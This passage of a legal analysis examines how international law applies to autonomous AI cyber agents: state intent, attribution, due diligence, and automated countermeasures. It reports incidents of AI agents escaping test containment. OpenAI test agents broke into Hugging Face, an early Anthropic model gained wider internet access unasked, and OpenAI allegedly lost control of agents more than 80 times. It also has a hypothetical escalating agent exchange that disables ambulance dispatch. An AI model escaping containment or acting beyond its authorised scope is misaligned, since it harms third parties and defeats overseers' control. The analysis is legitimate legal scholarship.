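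Buchan's approach also resembles negligence more than he admits. He says foreseeability differs from negligence because a state can be responsible even if it did everything reasonable to prevent the harm, as in his example of the nuclear facility. Yet he would excuse a state that had tested its agent thoroughly, in line with industry standards, if an outsider then tricked the agent. If those standards are poor, as they may well be for a new technology, a state could meet them and still release a dangerous agent.

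### Sovereignty and intervention

The other rules are clearer about intent. Schmitt and Haataja agree that a state can breach another's sovereignty by accident, but that intervention requires an intention to coerce.

| Rule | Must the state intend the result? | The railway agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of force | Yes | No threat |
| Use of force | Disputed | A breach for Buchan if the harm was foreseeable, but not if intent is necessary |
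| Prohibited intervention | Yes, it must intend to coerce | No intervention |
| Breach of sovereignty | No | A breach for most states that accept the rule |

Schmitt gives an example close to Buchan's, in which an autonomous program is supposed only to map a foreign system but unexpectedly damages it. On his account, this breaches sovereignty if the damage is serious enough. He also imagines a state that steals another country's vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and stop work to check their data, which delays the vaccine and disrupts the country's response to the pandemic. Under Schmitt's rule, the theft is not intervention because the state that committed it wasn't trying to influence that response.

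An agent's user can have intent even when the agent is free to choose its actions. Schmitt calls the contrary argument a "red herring", because people design these systems and decide to use them. As in Haataja's "AI Stuxnet" example, a state that sent the agent to force a change in railway policy intended to coerce, whatever method the agent chose. If the state wanted only files, it didn't intend to coerce, and the agent's choice doesn't change that.

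That could change while the operation is running. If the service learns on Monday that its agent has stopped the trains, and leaves it running until Friday because the chaos is useful in a trade dispute, it can no longer say that it didn't want the disruption.

These differences matter most to the United Kingdom, which can't claim a breach of sovereignty instead. An accident can't be an intervention. If Article 2(4) also requires intent, another state's agent could stop British trains for two weeks by mistake without breaching any of these rules. The UK has a strong reason to accept Buchan's view, although accepting it would also expose the UK's own agencies to responsibility for accidents.

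### Mistakes of fact

A state may also intend what its agent does but be wrong about the facts. For example, it might disable a hospital's server, believing it to be military. Human rights law and the law of armed conflict sometimes excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. It is unsettled whether the rules on force, sovereignty and intervention also do. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of using force to occupy the Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria argued that it had honestly believed the land was its own, or had made a reasonable mistake. The International Court of Justice awarded the peninsula to Cameroon in 2002 without deciding whether either argument would be a defence.

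The *Tallinn Manual* experts would excuse a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence, because failing to respond to an armed attack can be disastrous. Most would not excuse such a mistake about countermeasures, and the International Law Commission likewise says that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. Schmitt would generally reject the excuse unless the mistake shows that the state lacked an intention that the rule requires. Excusing the mistake would leave the victim to bear the consequences of someone else's error. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to bear the risk.

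The excuse of mistake is harder to apply when an agent chooses the target, because the excuse depends on what a person believed. If an officer studies a server and wrongly concludes that it is military, a court can ask whether that conclusion was reasonable. If an agent picks the server from among thousands, the officer may have no belief about that server, only a general belief that the agent can tell military servers from civilian ones. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on how well the state had tested the agent.

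## Whose agent it was, and what a state must prevent

How well a state tested its agent matters only once the victim knows which state to ask. Investigators and lawyers both call identifying that state "attribution", but they mean different things by it. Technical attribution traces an operation to particular machines, accounts and people. Legal attribution determines whether those people's actions count as the conduct of a state.

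Investigators can identify who or what carried out a cyber attack without establishing whether a state was behind it, and the reverse is also possible. Police might identify every member of a hacking group and never learn whether anyone hired them. An intelligence service might intercept a ministry's order for an attack without finding the computers that carried it out.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* splits attribution into identifying which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. If a victim state can show that another state's army ran the agent, it can hold that state responsible without naming the officer who gave the order, whose identity matters mainly for a criminal trial.

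### Five ways an act becomes a state's

The legal tests are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001) limited to the conduct of states. A state can act only through people, so the tests concern people and organisations, with software as their tool. Haataja, in the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, applies each test to autonomous cyber software and concludes that autonomy doesn't change the results.

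| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The state's own organs, such as its army, police or ministries | A military cyber unit launches an agent |
| 5 | Other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company with a legal mandate for offensive operations launches one |
| 7 | Organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey orders | An officer in the unit launches the agent after a superior has forbidden it |
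| 8 | Anyone who acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A gang sends an agent against a target that a ministry chose |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government declares a hacker group's operation to be its own |

Attribution is easy when a military unit runs the agent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 4 makes an organ's conduct the state's conduct, no matter what carried out the individual action. Writers on autonomous weapons often ask instead whether the state controlled the agent under Article 8, which complicates a simple argument because Article 8 is about people outside the state.

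According to an article in Just Security, the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This is true of most agents, which belong to companies and private users. It would be misleading if applied to an agent run by an army, because the army's decision to launch it is already an act of the state.

Article 7 covers disobedient officials, provided they act in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a French boarding-house owner and later killed him. Mexico was responsible even if they had defied orders, because they were in uniform and had used their barracks. Haataja imagines a digital equivalent, in which an official secretly alters Stuxnet so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. If the code arrives through servers that the victim already associates with a state agency, the servers,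 like the uniforms, will make the act look official, and the state will probably be responsible.

But that clue helps only once the victim knows an official was behind the attack. The *Tallinn Manual* says that tracing an operation to government infrastructure is usually not enough to attribute it to that government, since an outsider may have taken over the infrastructure.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that would make states responsible for their autonomous cyber weapons unless the system had passed a numerical test of human control and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This exception would weaken the present law. Article 4 contains no such defence, and an agent that exceeds its limits is still the tool of the unit that launched it.

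A state couldn't avoid responsibility by making its agent a legal person either. A 2016 report for the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. Haataja considers a state that gives software this status and then blames the software, and finds that the factual link to the people who created the agent would still be enough to attribute the agent's conduct to the state.

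### Contractors and criminal groups

Under Article 5, a contractor's conduct counts as the state's if the law gives the contractor governmental powers and the contractor is using them. In a *Tallinn Manual* example, a state authorises a company to defend government networks by passive means only, but the company breaks into an attacker's server. The state is responsible because the break-in was incidental to the job. It would not be responsible if the company used its tools for ordinary crime.

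Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a large new group of contractors. The US presidential memorandum of August 2026 directs officials to create a programme in which approved companies run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control and oversight. It does not exclude AI agents. If a company's agent damages a foreign hospital during an approved operation, the United States would struggle to call that a private act.

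Under the memorandum, a target can be any foreign criminal group that is not part of a government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction", and a group is presumed private unless American intelligence can show otherwise. A gang that steals for itself all year but follows a ministry's instructions for one week would still meet that test. Under Article 8, however, that week's operation is attributable to the state. An American company could therefore disrupt a state's operation after mistaking it for private crime.

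Article 8 has three grounds (instructions, direction and control), and any one is enough. Lawyers disagree about how specific instructions must be. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice required instructions for each operation in which a violation occurred. James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the articles, thought that a state which gives open-ended instructions may be responsible for whatever is incidental to the task. This disagreement matters more with agents. If a ministry tells a contractor to "get into their energy companies" and the contractor's agent breaks into 200 of them, Crawford's reading covers all 200. Under the court's stricter reading, someone would first have to decide whether the break-ins were one operation or 200.

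### Effective control and overall control

If there were no instructions, the victim must usually prove that the state had effective control of the particular operation, the test that the International Court of Justice applied in *Nicaragua*. The court held that the United States did not meet this test by financing, organising and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operation as a whole.

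In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found the *Nicaragua* test unpersuasive and applied one of overall control instead (Álvarez Ortega, 2015). A state met this test for an organised armed group if it paid or equipped the group and also helped plan or coordinate its general activity. The court rejected this test in *Bosnian Genocide*, at least for deciding whether a state is responsible, because it would make states answer for crimes they had not chosen. The Commission's commentary also follows the court.

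Suppose a state pays a ransomware gang, gives it a cyber agent and meets its leaders each month to discuss priorities. The gang then sends the agent against a foreign hospital on its own initiative. The state lacked effective control because it had no say in that attack, but whether it had overall control is arguable. The practical objection to the court's effective control test is that a state can deliberately avoid meeting it by supporting a gang in every way short of giving orders.

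Switching tests would help victims less than it seems, though, because *Tadić* reserved the less strict standard for groups with a military-style hierarchy. The judgment still required specific instructions or later public approval for individuals and loosely organised groups, which include many hacking groups.

When the agent belongs to a contractor, the test applies to the state's control over the contractor. Haataja argues that the state needs effective control of the contractor when the contractor programs and deploys the agent, and that this control doesn't lapse just because the agent then works alone for months. However, the *Tallinn Manual* says that effective control includes the ability to order an operation to stop. Read literally, this would let a state weaken the case against it by having its contractor build an agent that nobody can stop. Haataja's approach avoids that result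 and seems better.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a hacking group that the FBI calls QTFY, whose scanning and relay platforms the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The client list is good evidence of a business relationship, but to attribute the group's 2024 intrusion at the US National Institutes of Health to China under Article 8, Washington would also have to show that a state client ordered or controlled the intrusion.

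### What agents do to the evidence

Reused tools and habits helped identify the attackers behind NotPetya. The 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers relied partly on a reused password-stealing routine, disk-wiping logic from the same group's earlier attacks, and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. None of these clues would have been enough alone, but they all pointed to the same group.

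Such clues are weaker when attackers share their tools, as with ARTEX. In July 2026 an attacker sent up to eight agents against Taiwanese government systems for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Lee, the attacker had built the tool from two open-source agent frameworks. The Israeli security company Dream, which analysed the attack, suspected a link to China. It could not tell which model the agents used, though knowing the model would not have identified its user.

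Model providers' records can offset some of this loss. When an attacker uses a hosted model, as in the Claude Code campaign, the provider may hold the account details, the payment record and every instruction. These records could be better evidence than anything on the victim's machines. If investigators can connect the account to a state, an order to an agent to attack a named ministry by Friday is close to direct proof of instructions under Article 8.

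Private companies hold these records and largely decide what to do with them. Lee complains that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse. If the attacker runs an open model on its own computers, no provider has a log. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models, so provider logs, the best new source of evidence, may be missing in the cases where investigators most want them.

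The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. This requirement is most useful for accidents, because a provider may never learn that a spy agency was a customer.

### If the agents had hit a foreign ministry

Hugging Face could reconstruct what OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into its systems in July 2026, but it could not identify the model. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face's chief executive suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

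Both companies are American, so no state had a claim against another. Suppose instead that the agents had expected to find their test answers on a Norwegian government server. Norway would have dealt with a sophisticated intrusion for five days without knowing who was behind it, and might well have suspected a hostile state. After OpenAI's announcement, it would have known whose agents they were but would still have had trouble finding a state to hold responsible.

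None of the articles on attribution would apply. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and no law had given it governmental powers for this test. It has an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems, but selling to a state does not make a company part of it. The US government did not order or control the test, and did not adopt the result as its own. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI itself did not instruct the agents to do this or foresee it, and learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's disclosure.

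The answer would change if a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, rather than a private laboratory, had been running the test. If one of its agents escaped and broke into the same server, Article 4 would attribute the break-in to Britain. Norway would then only have to show a breach, most likely of its sovereignty, which Britain would dispute.

### The duty not to look away

Norway's main claim against the United States would rest on due diligence, which concerns what a state failed to prevent. The International Law Commission's articles expressly provide that a state's failure to act can be a wrongful act.

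The leading case on what a state must prevent is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them and had warned nobody. The court said that every state is obliged not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

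The case suits cyber operations because the victim won without identifying who laid the mines. Albania was responsible for failing to warn of them, not for laying them. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* mentions a proposal to turn due diligence into a rule of attribution, under which the attack itself would count as the negligent state's act. The national positions it collects instead treat due diligence as a duty of conduct. A state must make a reasonable effort within its means, but does not breach the duty just because the effort fails.

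States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 they endorsed a similarly worded but voluntary UN norm. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the duty's legal status among the main points of contention.

| State or organisation | Is there a binding duty in cyberspace? | What the state must know |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Yes | It knows or has reason to know, which nobody may presume from its control of the territory |
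| Netherlands | Yes | It knows or should know |
| Norway | Yes | It knows, or would have learned in the normal course of events |
| Ireland | Yes | It knows or ought to know, and some identifiable risks also count |
| Canada | It describes an expectation | It knows |
| New Zealand | Not yet convinced | If there is a duty, actual knowledge only |
| Israel, United Kingdom | No, the norm is voluntary | Not applicable |
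| United States | Not established | Not applicable |

Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and several other states also accept a binding duty. But the United States wrote in the 2021 UN compendium that it had not found the state practice and *opinio juris* to support a general obligation. The American position is a serious obstacle for Norway, because many of the leading AI laboratories are American.

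Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, object to treating this as all or nothing. They describe a patchwork of protective duties in different parts of international law, some of which may apply even if no special cyber rule exists. Costa Rica, for instance, relies on a separate customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which applies even if the activity causing the harm is lawful.

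For Norway, the voluntary norm would be a poor substitute for the duty in *Corfu Channel*, because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which a private company can't commit by itself. Read literally, the norm doesn't cover an accident in a private laboratory. The wording of *Corfu Channel* is broader, because an act can be contrary to Norway's rights even if no state committed it.

Norway would also need to show that the harm was serious enough. The Netherlands, Ireland, Czechia and Norway require serious adverse consequences, and Denmark excludes minor disruption. Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and access credentials. The same loss at a ministry might not count as serious unless the data were sensitive or essential systems had to shut down.

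### Whether hosting a laboratory is knowledge enough

The United States certainly knew in July 2026 that companies on its territory were testing offensive agents. It probably didn't know that one was inside Hugging Face's systems, since OpenAI says it didn't know either. Whether knowing about the testing is enough, or the state must have known about the intrusion itself, depends on what its duty to prevent harm requires.

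If a state only has to stop operations that it knows are under way, merely hosting a laboratory is clearly not enough to breach the duty. The African Union, Austria and the court in *Corfu Channel* all say that control of territory does not prove knowledge of what happens there, and governments generally reject any duty to monitor all networks. This version of the duty would also do little about agents, because a model that can take over a test network in about five hours may well finish before a foreign ministry has worked out whom to contact.

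A duty to prevent harm would matter more, but fewer states clearly accept one. Ireland says that a state must act if it is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction "intend to conduct cyber activities" that could seriously harm another state. A laboratory running a test does not intend to attack anyone, so it is unclear whether Ireland's wording covers it. Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities of any kind, but also says there is no general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Austria expects the standard of care to change with technology and with new assessments of risk. Just Security says more directly that states arguably have to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

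Israel gives the best argument against such a duty. Due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a state usually oversees the polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. That is a good reason not to hold a government responsible for every hijacked router, but it is much less convincing for a leading AI laboratory, which is rather like a power plant in having a known address, a few identifiable executives and enormous computing needs.

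The United States could hardly argue that it lacked the means to act. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Cameron notes that this was an export control, not a safety regime for AI. Still, it shows that a month before the Hugging Face incident, Washington could intervene quickly in a laboratory's activities.

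Evidence of the risk was also public. In April, Anthropic had reported that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a test environment when told to try, then gained wider internet access without being asked. Even so, a claim based on the July incident would probably fail, given the modest harm, the American position on the law and the lack of any specific warning. OpenAI has since written that it expects intrusions by agents to become more common. A government that reads this and does not ask laboratories about containment will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a second incident.

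A state therefore does not seem responsible for an escape merely because it hosts the laboratory. But if the state accepts that due diligence includes prevention, hosting the laboratory may oblige it to take basic precautions, such as setting rules on containment and prompt reporting of escapes.

### California sues OpenAI

Domestic law can apply to the company directly. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of being a public nuisance and of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up profits from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that California also relies on its Unfair Competition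 Law and seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

This approach avoids a problem that prosecutors would face. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, HSF Kramer notes that someone must have intended the access and known it was unauthorised, and it is hard to identify such a person at OpenAI. California's case is about the company's decisions before the agents escaped. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. The second allegation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on either allegation.

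OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since models from several companies reached real systems during tests that summer. But it also implies that the risk was widely known, which doesn't obviously help a defendant accused of ignoring it.

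A foreign ministry could not rely on California to protect it, but it could bring its own civil claim against the company. It would have to prove matters such as negligence and loss, which courts routinely decide, and would not need to show that any state was involved. Getting the records might be the hard part. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

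The suit also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Article 4 covers organs at every level of government, so in international law California's attorney general is an organ of the United States. If another agent escapes and does serious damage abroad, the United States may have difficulty arguing that nobody in an American government had reason to expect it.

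## Automated defence and the right to respond

A lawsuit like California's can take years, and a government under cyberattack will usually want to stop the attack directly. The obvious defence against an agent that works in minutes is another agent. International law doesn't forbid automated responses as such, but a state needs a legal ground to act outside its own network, and most grounds depend on facts that a machine may not have.

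### Four lawful responses

| Response | What triggers it | Main conditions | Must the target be the responsible state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Any unfriendly act, even a lawful one | The response must itself be lawful | No |
| Countermeasure | A wrongful act by a state | Articles 49 to 53 on state responsibility | Yes |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | It is the only way to protect that interest, and it does not seriously harm another state's essential interests | No |
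| Self-defence | An armed attack | Force is necessary, proportionate and prompt | Yes, though states disagree about attacks by armed groups |

Stroppa concludes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that retorsion is the only self-help measure a state could leave to software, and even then only with caution. An agent that blocks a foreign address, slows an intruder's connection or lures the intruder into a decoy server does nothing unlawful, so nobody has to work out who the intruder is or whether it broke a rule.

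One of her examples is legally riskier. She suggests that an agent could gain access to the attacker's network without using that access, and leave officials to decide what to do next. The African Union treats unauthorised access by a state as a breach of sovereignty in itself, so on that view the response would not be retorsion. An automated response is legally safe mainly while it stays inside the defender's own network.

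### What a machine can check in seconds

Countermeasures are the natural legal basis for active defence. Schmitt notes that a victim state may disrupt systems in the responsible state that are unrelated to the attack, even private ones, if the aim is to make that state stop. The law attaches many conditions to countermeasures.

| Condition | Article | Could an agent check it in seconds? |
|---|---|---|
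| A state has committed a wrongful act | 49 | Rarely, because the same commands from a criminal gang would not qualify |
| The target is the state responsible | 49 | Only if people have already gathered the evidence |
| The aim is to make that state comply, not to punish it | 49 | People can set the aim in advance, and the agent can check that the attack is still going on |
| The effects are reversible as far as possible | 49 | Yes for the method, much less for the consequences |
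| It involves no force and respects fundamental human rights and diplomatic premises | 50 | Partly, since an agent can avoid a list of embassy addresses but may not know who depends on a server |
| It is proportionate to the injury | 51 | Only roughly, while the victim is still counting its losses |
| The victim has called on the state to comply, given notice and offered talks | 52 | It can send the message, but it can't get a considered reply |
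| It ends once the state has complied | 53 | Partly, since it can see that an attack has stopped but not whether the state has paid compensation |

Stroppa thinks machines fail most of these tests because nobody can encode qualitative judgement in a program. That argument is dated, because a language-model agent can weigh qualitative factors and could probably write a passable memo on proportionality. The stronger objection is that the agent may lack the evidence it needs. The link between an attack and a government may be an intercepted phone call or a payment, and an agent that has only the network logs can't make up for that missing evidence by reasoning well.

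A state can do some of the attribution beforehand. If its intelligence service has spent a year watching a foreign military unit operate a particular server, the state can put that server on a list, which the agent can check in a fraction of a second. A human has then made the judgement, but it can become outdated, since the unit may abandon the server and a gang may take it over.

### Demands and notice

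Article 52 allows "urgent countermeasures" to preserve the victim's rights, but it waives only the duties to give notice and offer negotiations. Stroppa therefore argues that the victim must call on the other state to stop even in an emergency. She acknowledges that a few scholars doubt whether customary law requires this demand, but the text of the article supports her. On her reading, an agent that hacks back at the first sign of an attack will usually have done so without the required demand.

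Governments have objected mainly to the duty to give notice before responding. France, the Netherlands and the United States reject this duty where a warning would let the other side prepare. The United Kingdom objects because notice could expose secret capabilities. Israel, Canada and Norway also accept that some cases are too urgent for notice.

Schmitt thinks these positions allow an automatic response if the state can give a convincing reason for acting without warning. His example is an attack on critical infrastructure that the victim can defeat only by exploiting an undisclosed flaw in the attacker's systems. But the exception requires a judgement about each case, so a standing instruction never to give notice would be hard to defend.

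A demand made early in a campaign might cover responses to later attacks, but it would not help against the first. If a state's agent shuts down thousands of firms every Monday, the victim state can demand on Tuesday that the attacks stop and have an automated response ready for the following Monday.

### Acting for another state

Small states may want an ally's agents to defend them. It is unsettled whether the ally can take countermeasures on their behalf, and the International Law Commission deliberately left the question open in Article 54.

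Estonia said in 2019 that states which are not directly injured may take countermeasures in support of one that is. France rejected such collective countermeasures the same year. New Zealand has said it is open to them in limited circumstances. Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice or *opinio juris* to conclude that the law permits them, though it accepts that a state can help a victim that asks for assistance.

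This matters for any defence agent that allies share. Suppose Canada runs an agent that disables a Russian server in response to an attack on Estonia. Estonia would consider this lawful if the other conditions were met, but Canada's published view suggests it isn't. If Canada instead gave Estonia the software and Estonian officers ran it, the operation would look much more like assistance, even if the code and the effect on the server were identical.

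### Necessity and self-defence

Necessity seems better suited to automated defence than countermeasures are, because it requires neither a wrongful act nor an identified attacker. It can justify action against a state that did nothing wrong, which Schmitt sees as filling a gap that countermeasures leave.

The remaining conditions are strict. The interest at stake must be essential, so an attack on a nuclear power station's visitor-booking page would not qualify just because the station matters. A state also can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. The International Law Commission's commentary requires the contribution to be substantial, which leaves open whether a government that ignored a known flaw for months can still plead necessity. France says that invoking necessity is a political decision for each case. Schmitt is slightly more open to automation but says that it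 would have to be programmed very carefully. If the response harms another state's essential interests, failing to foresee the harm is no excuse.

Self-defence leaves the least room for error. An agent would have to judge whether an operation is an armed attack while its effects were still unfolding. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about the facts excuses a state, but Schmitt says a mistake about the law clearly does not. If a programmer tells an agent to use force whenever card payments fail, the mistake is about the law, and accurate data about the payments would not excuse the state.

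The agent's task also depends on whose view of the law it follows. France limits self-defence to attacks that come directly or indirectly from states. Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States also accept it against armed groups acting independently of any state. An agent that follows the French view must link the attack to a state, while one that follows the American view may have to judge whether the country where the group operates is "unable or unwilling" to stop it, which is difficult even for diplomats.

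### Margulies on speed and proportionality

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, worries more about victims who respond too slowly or too weakly. If the law required a response to match the original injury exactly, a careful state that couldn't measure either one would respond too weakly, and the attacker would benefit. He would give victims some leeway, which he calls a "margin of appreciation".

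His main authority is the *Air Service* arbitration of 1978. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. In response, Washington threatened to close Air France's route between Paris and Los Angeles. The tribunal found that the threat was not "clearly disproportionate", although it affected more traffic than France's refusal. It said that proportionality can at best be judged approximately.

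The leeway has limits. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Margulies concludes that a countermeasure should not damage an interest much more important than the one the victim lost.

Below the use-of-force threshold, he generally approves of flooding a system with traffic until it stops responding, because the system recovers when the flood ends. But a flood can last for weeks, and some of its effects are permanent, such as the losses of an investor who couldn't sell a falling share while the system was down.

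He contrasts two attacks above the threshold. In an all-out attack on a power grid, the victim may have no time to check whether its firewalls are holding or whether a milder response would work. He would let the victim test those options in advance and program its agent accordingly. If officials instead find infected emails in the inboxes of a power station's staff, they have time to warn people and search the network, so immediate force would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

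He also gives an example of how much force the victim may use. If an attack damages machinery in one defence plant, he would let the victim hit the control systems of several of the attacker's plants, but not destroy the national grid. Allowing several plants for one seems generous, because self-defence permits what is needed to end the attack, and it isn't obvious why damaging more factories would end it.

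Margulies wants states to take four precautions in exchange for leeway. They should map an adversary's networks before any attack, have different systems check each other's conclusions, help repair unintended damage, and hold independent reviews of how their agents performed. He says the law is moving toward a binding duty to take these precautions. Under existing law, he claims only that they are evidence that a response was proportionate.

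Cross-checking is the easiest of the four to accept. An attacker that can mislead one system may fail to mislead two, provided the systems are different. Two copies of the same language model would probably both follow the same planted instruction.

The mapping requirement is more troubling. In Margulies's example, a state hides malware in another government's networks long before any dispute, to monitor them and strike back from inside if an attack begins. He regards the spying as a public good because it makes responses more accurate. But the other government would find dormant code that could attack it, which is what American officials complain about in the Volt Typhoon case. If every state took this precaution, each would have grounds to accuse the others of pre-positioning.

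Margulies and Schmitt treat harm to third states differently. Margulies counts accidental damage when judging whether a countermeasure is proportionate, and would give that damage less weight if the responding state promptly supplied a repair. Schmitt holds that a countermeasure excuses the responding state only for breaching obligations it owes to the state that did wrong. If the countermeasure permanently disables systems in a third state, it violates that state's sovereignty, even if it is proportionate to the original injury. Schmitt's view seems right, because a state that has done nothing wrong has no reason to accept damage just because another state's response was proportionate.

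### The hospital server

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to disrupt a port in country A. It hijacks a server at a hospital in country B and attacks from there. Both countries have defence agents that are allowed to act abroad.

| Time | What happens | Was it lawful? | What was the mistake? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The service uses the hospital's server to jam the port's cargo system | No, if the disruption is serious enough | None, since it acted deliberately | The service |
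| 02:01 | A's agent blocks the server's traffic, and the port recovers | Yes | None | Nobody needed to |
| 02:03 | A's agent floods the server to stop the attack at its source, and ambulance dispatch in B fails | Almost certainly not | It treated the server's owner as the attacker and didn't know what else the server did | The officials in A who let the agent act abroad |
| 02:05 | B's agent traces the flood to A's government network and floods that network, which halts customs clearance | Possibly | It classified A's blunder as a deliberate attack on a hospital | B's duty officer |
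| 02:07 | A's agent classifies B's reply as a second wave and floods 40 more servers in B | No | It ignored the effect of its own flood | A's duty officer, by switching the agent off |

A has no good legal ground for what its agent did at 02:03. A could not take countermeasures against B, because B had committed no wrongful act. B didn't know about the hijacking, so it hadn't breached any duty of due diligence either. A cannot plead necessity, because the port was already safe and losing ambulance dispatch seriously harms an essential interest of B. Most states that accept sovereignty as a rule would consider putting patients at risk a breach of it. If B were the United Kingdom, it might find no breach, because A's agent wasn't trying to coerce anyone.

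B's reply is the most defensible countermeasure in the chain because A had done wrong, the flood was still running, and B's agent had identified the right state. Identifying the right state was partly luck, since B's agent might have hit a fourth country if A had sent its flood through hijacked computers there. B also made no demand first, which on Stroppa's reading is enough to make the reply unlawful.

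If B's reply was a lawful countermeasure, A had no right to respond with a countermeasure of its own. Even if B's reply was flawed, A could probably have ended the exchange at any point by stopping its flood.

At 02:01, A could have telephoned B's national computer emergency team and asked it to take the server offline. With B's consent, A's agent could even have disabled the server itself. Acting quickly was useful for the block but did only harm afterwards, since the port would have lost nothing by waiting the half hour that B's team might have needed.

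Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, cites a UN research institute's warning that a third state could deliberately set two adversaries' automated systems against each other. To do this, the state would only need to know or guess how each system reacts.

### Whether cyber operations escalate

Governments have exchanged hostile cyber operations for decades, and none is known to have led directly to a war. Deeks reports two explanations from scholars who think fears of escalation are overblown. A victim that wants to retaliate may lack the tools or the knowledge of its opponent's weaknesses, and leaders are often reluctant to respond at all.

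The dispute between Iran and Albania fits this pattern fairly well. After Albania cut diplomatic relations over the July 2022 attack, another wave of attacks hit its government systems. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency thought Iran was probably retaliating. The dispute got worse but didn't turn into an armed conflict.

Deeks thinks highly autonomous systems could weaken the restraints. They may find ways into an opponent's network faster, and they make it harder for a government to signal its intentions. They may also interact in ways nobody planned. The usual comparison is with stock-market "flash crashes", such as the one on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another.

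The first of these concerns has grown since Deeks wrote, because agents can now find weaknesses on demand, though not instantly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the Zero Energy test network took more than five hours, which is long enough for a government to involve a person in the decision. A state that replies within seconds has to rely on something crude, like a flood of traffic, or on access it prepared in advance. The flash-crash comparison therefore fits pre-positioned agents better than agents that start from scratch.

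Markets also have an advantage that networks lack. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone, while nobody has the authority to pause two governments' agents.

The historical record is good evidence that governments usually hold back when people make the decisions, but much weaker evidence about automated replies, because no publicly known exchange between states seems to have involved two agents responding to each other. Short outages for bystanders, like the one at the hospital, seem likelier than war, but the rare bad outcome is still worth worrying about. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was willing to consider automated counterattacks but warned that one might accidentally cause an airliner to crash.

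### What governments plan

The White House published its current cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of its six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that the strategy promises to "unleash" private companies by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks.

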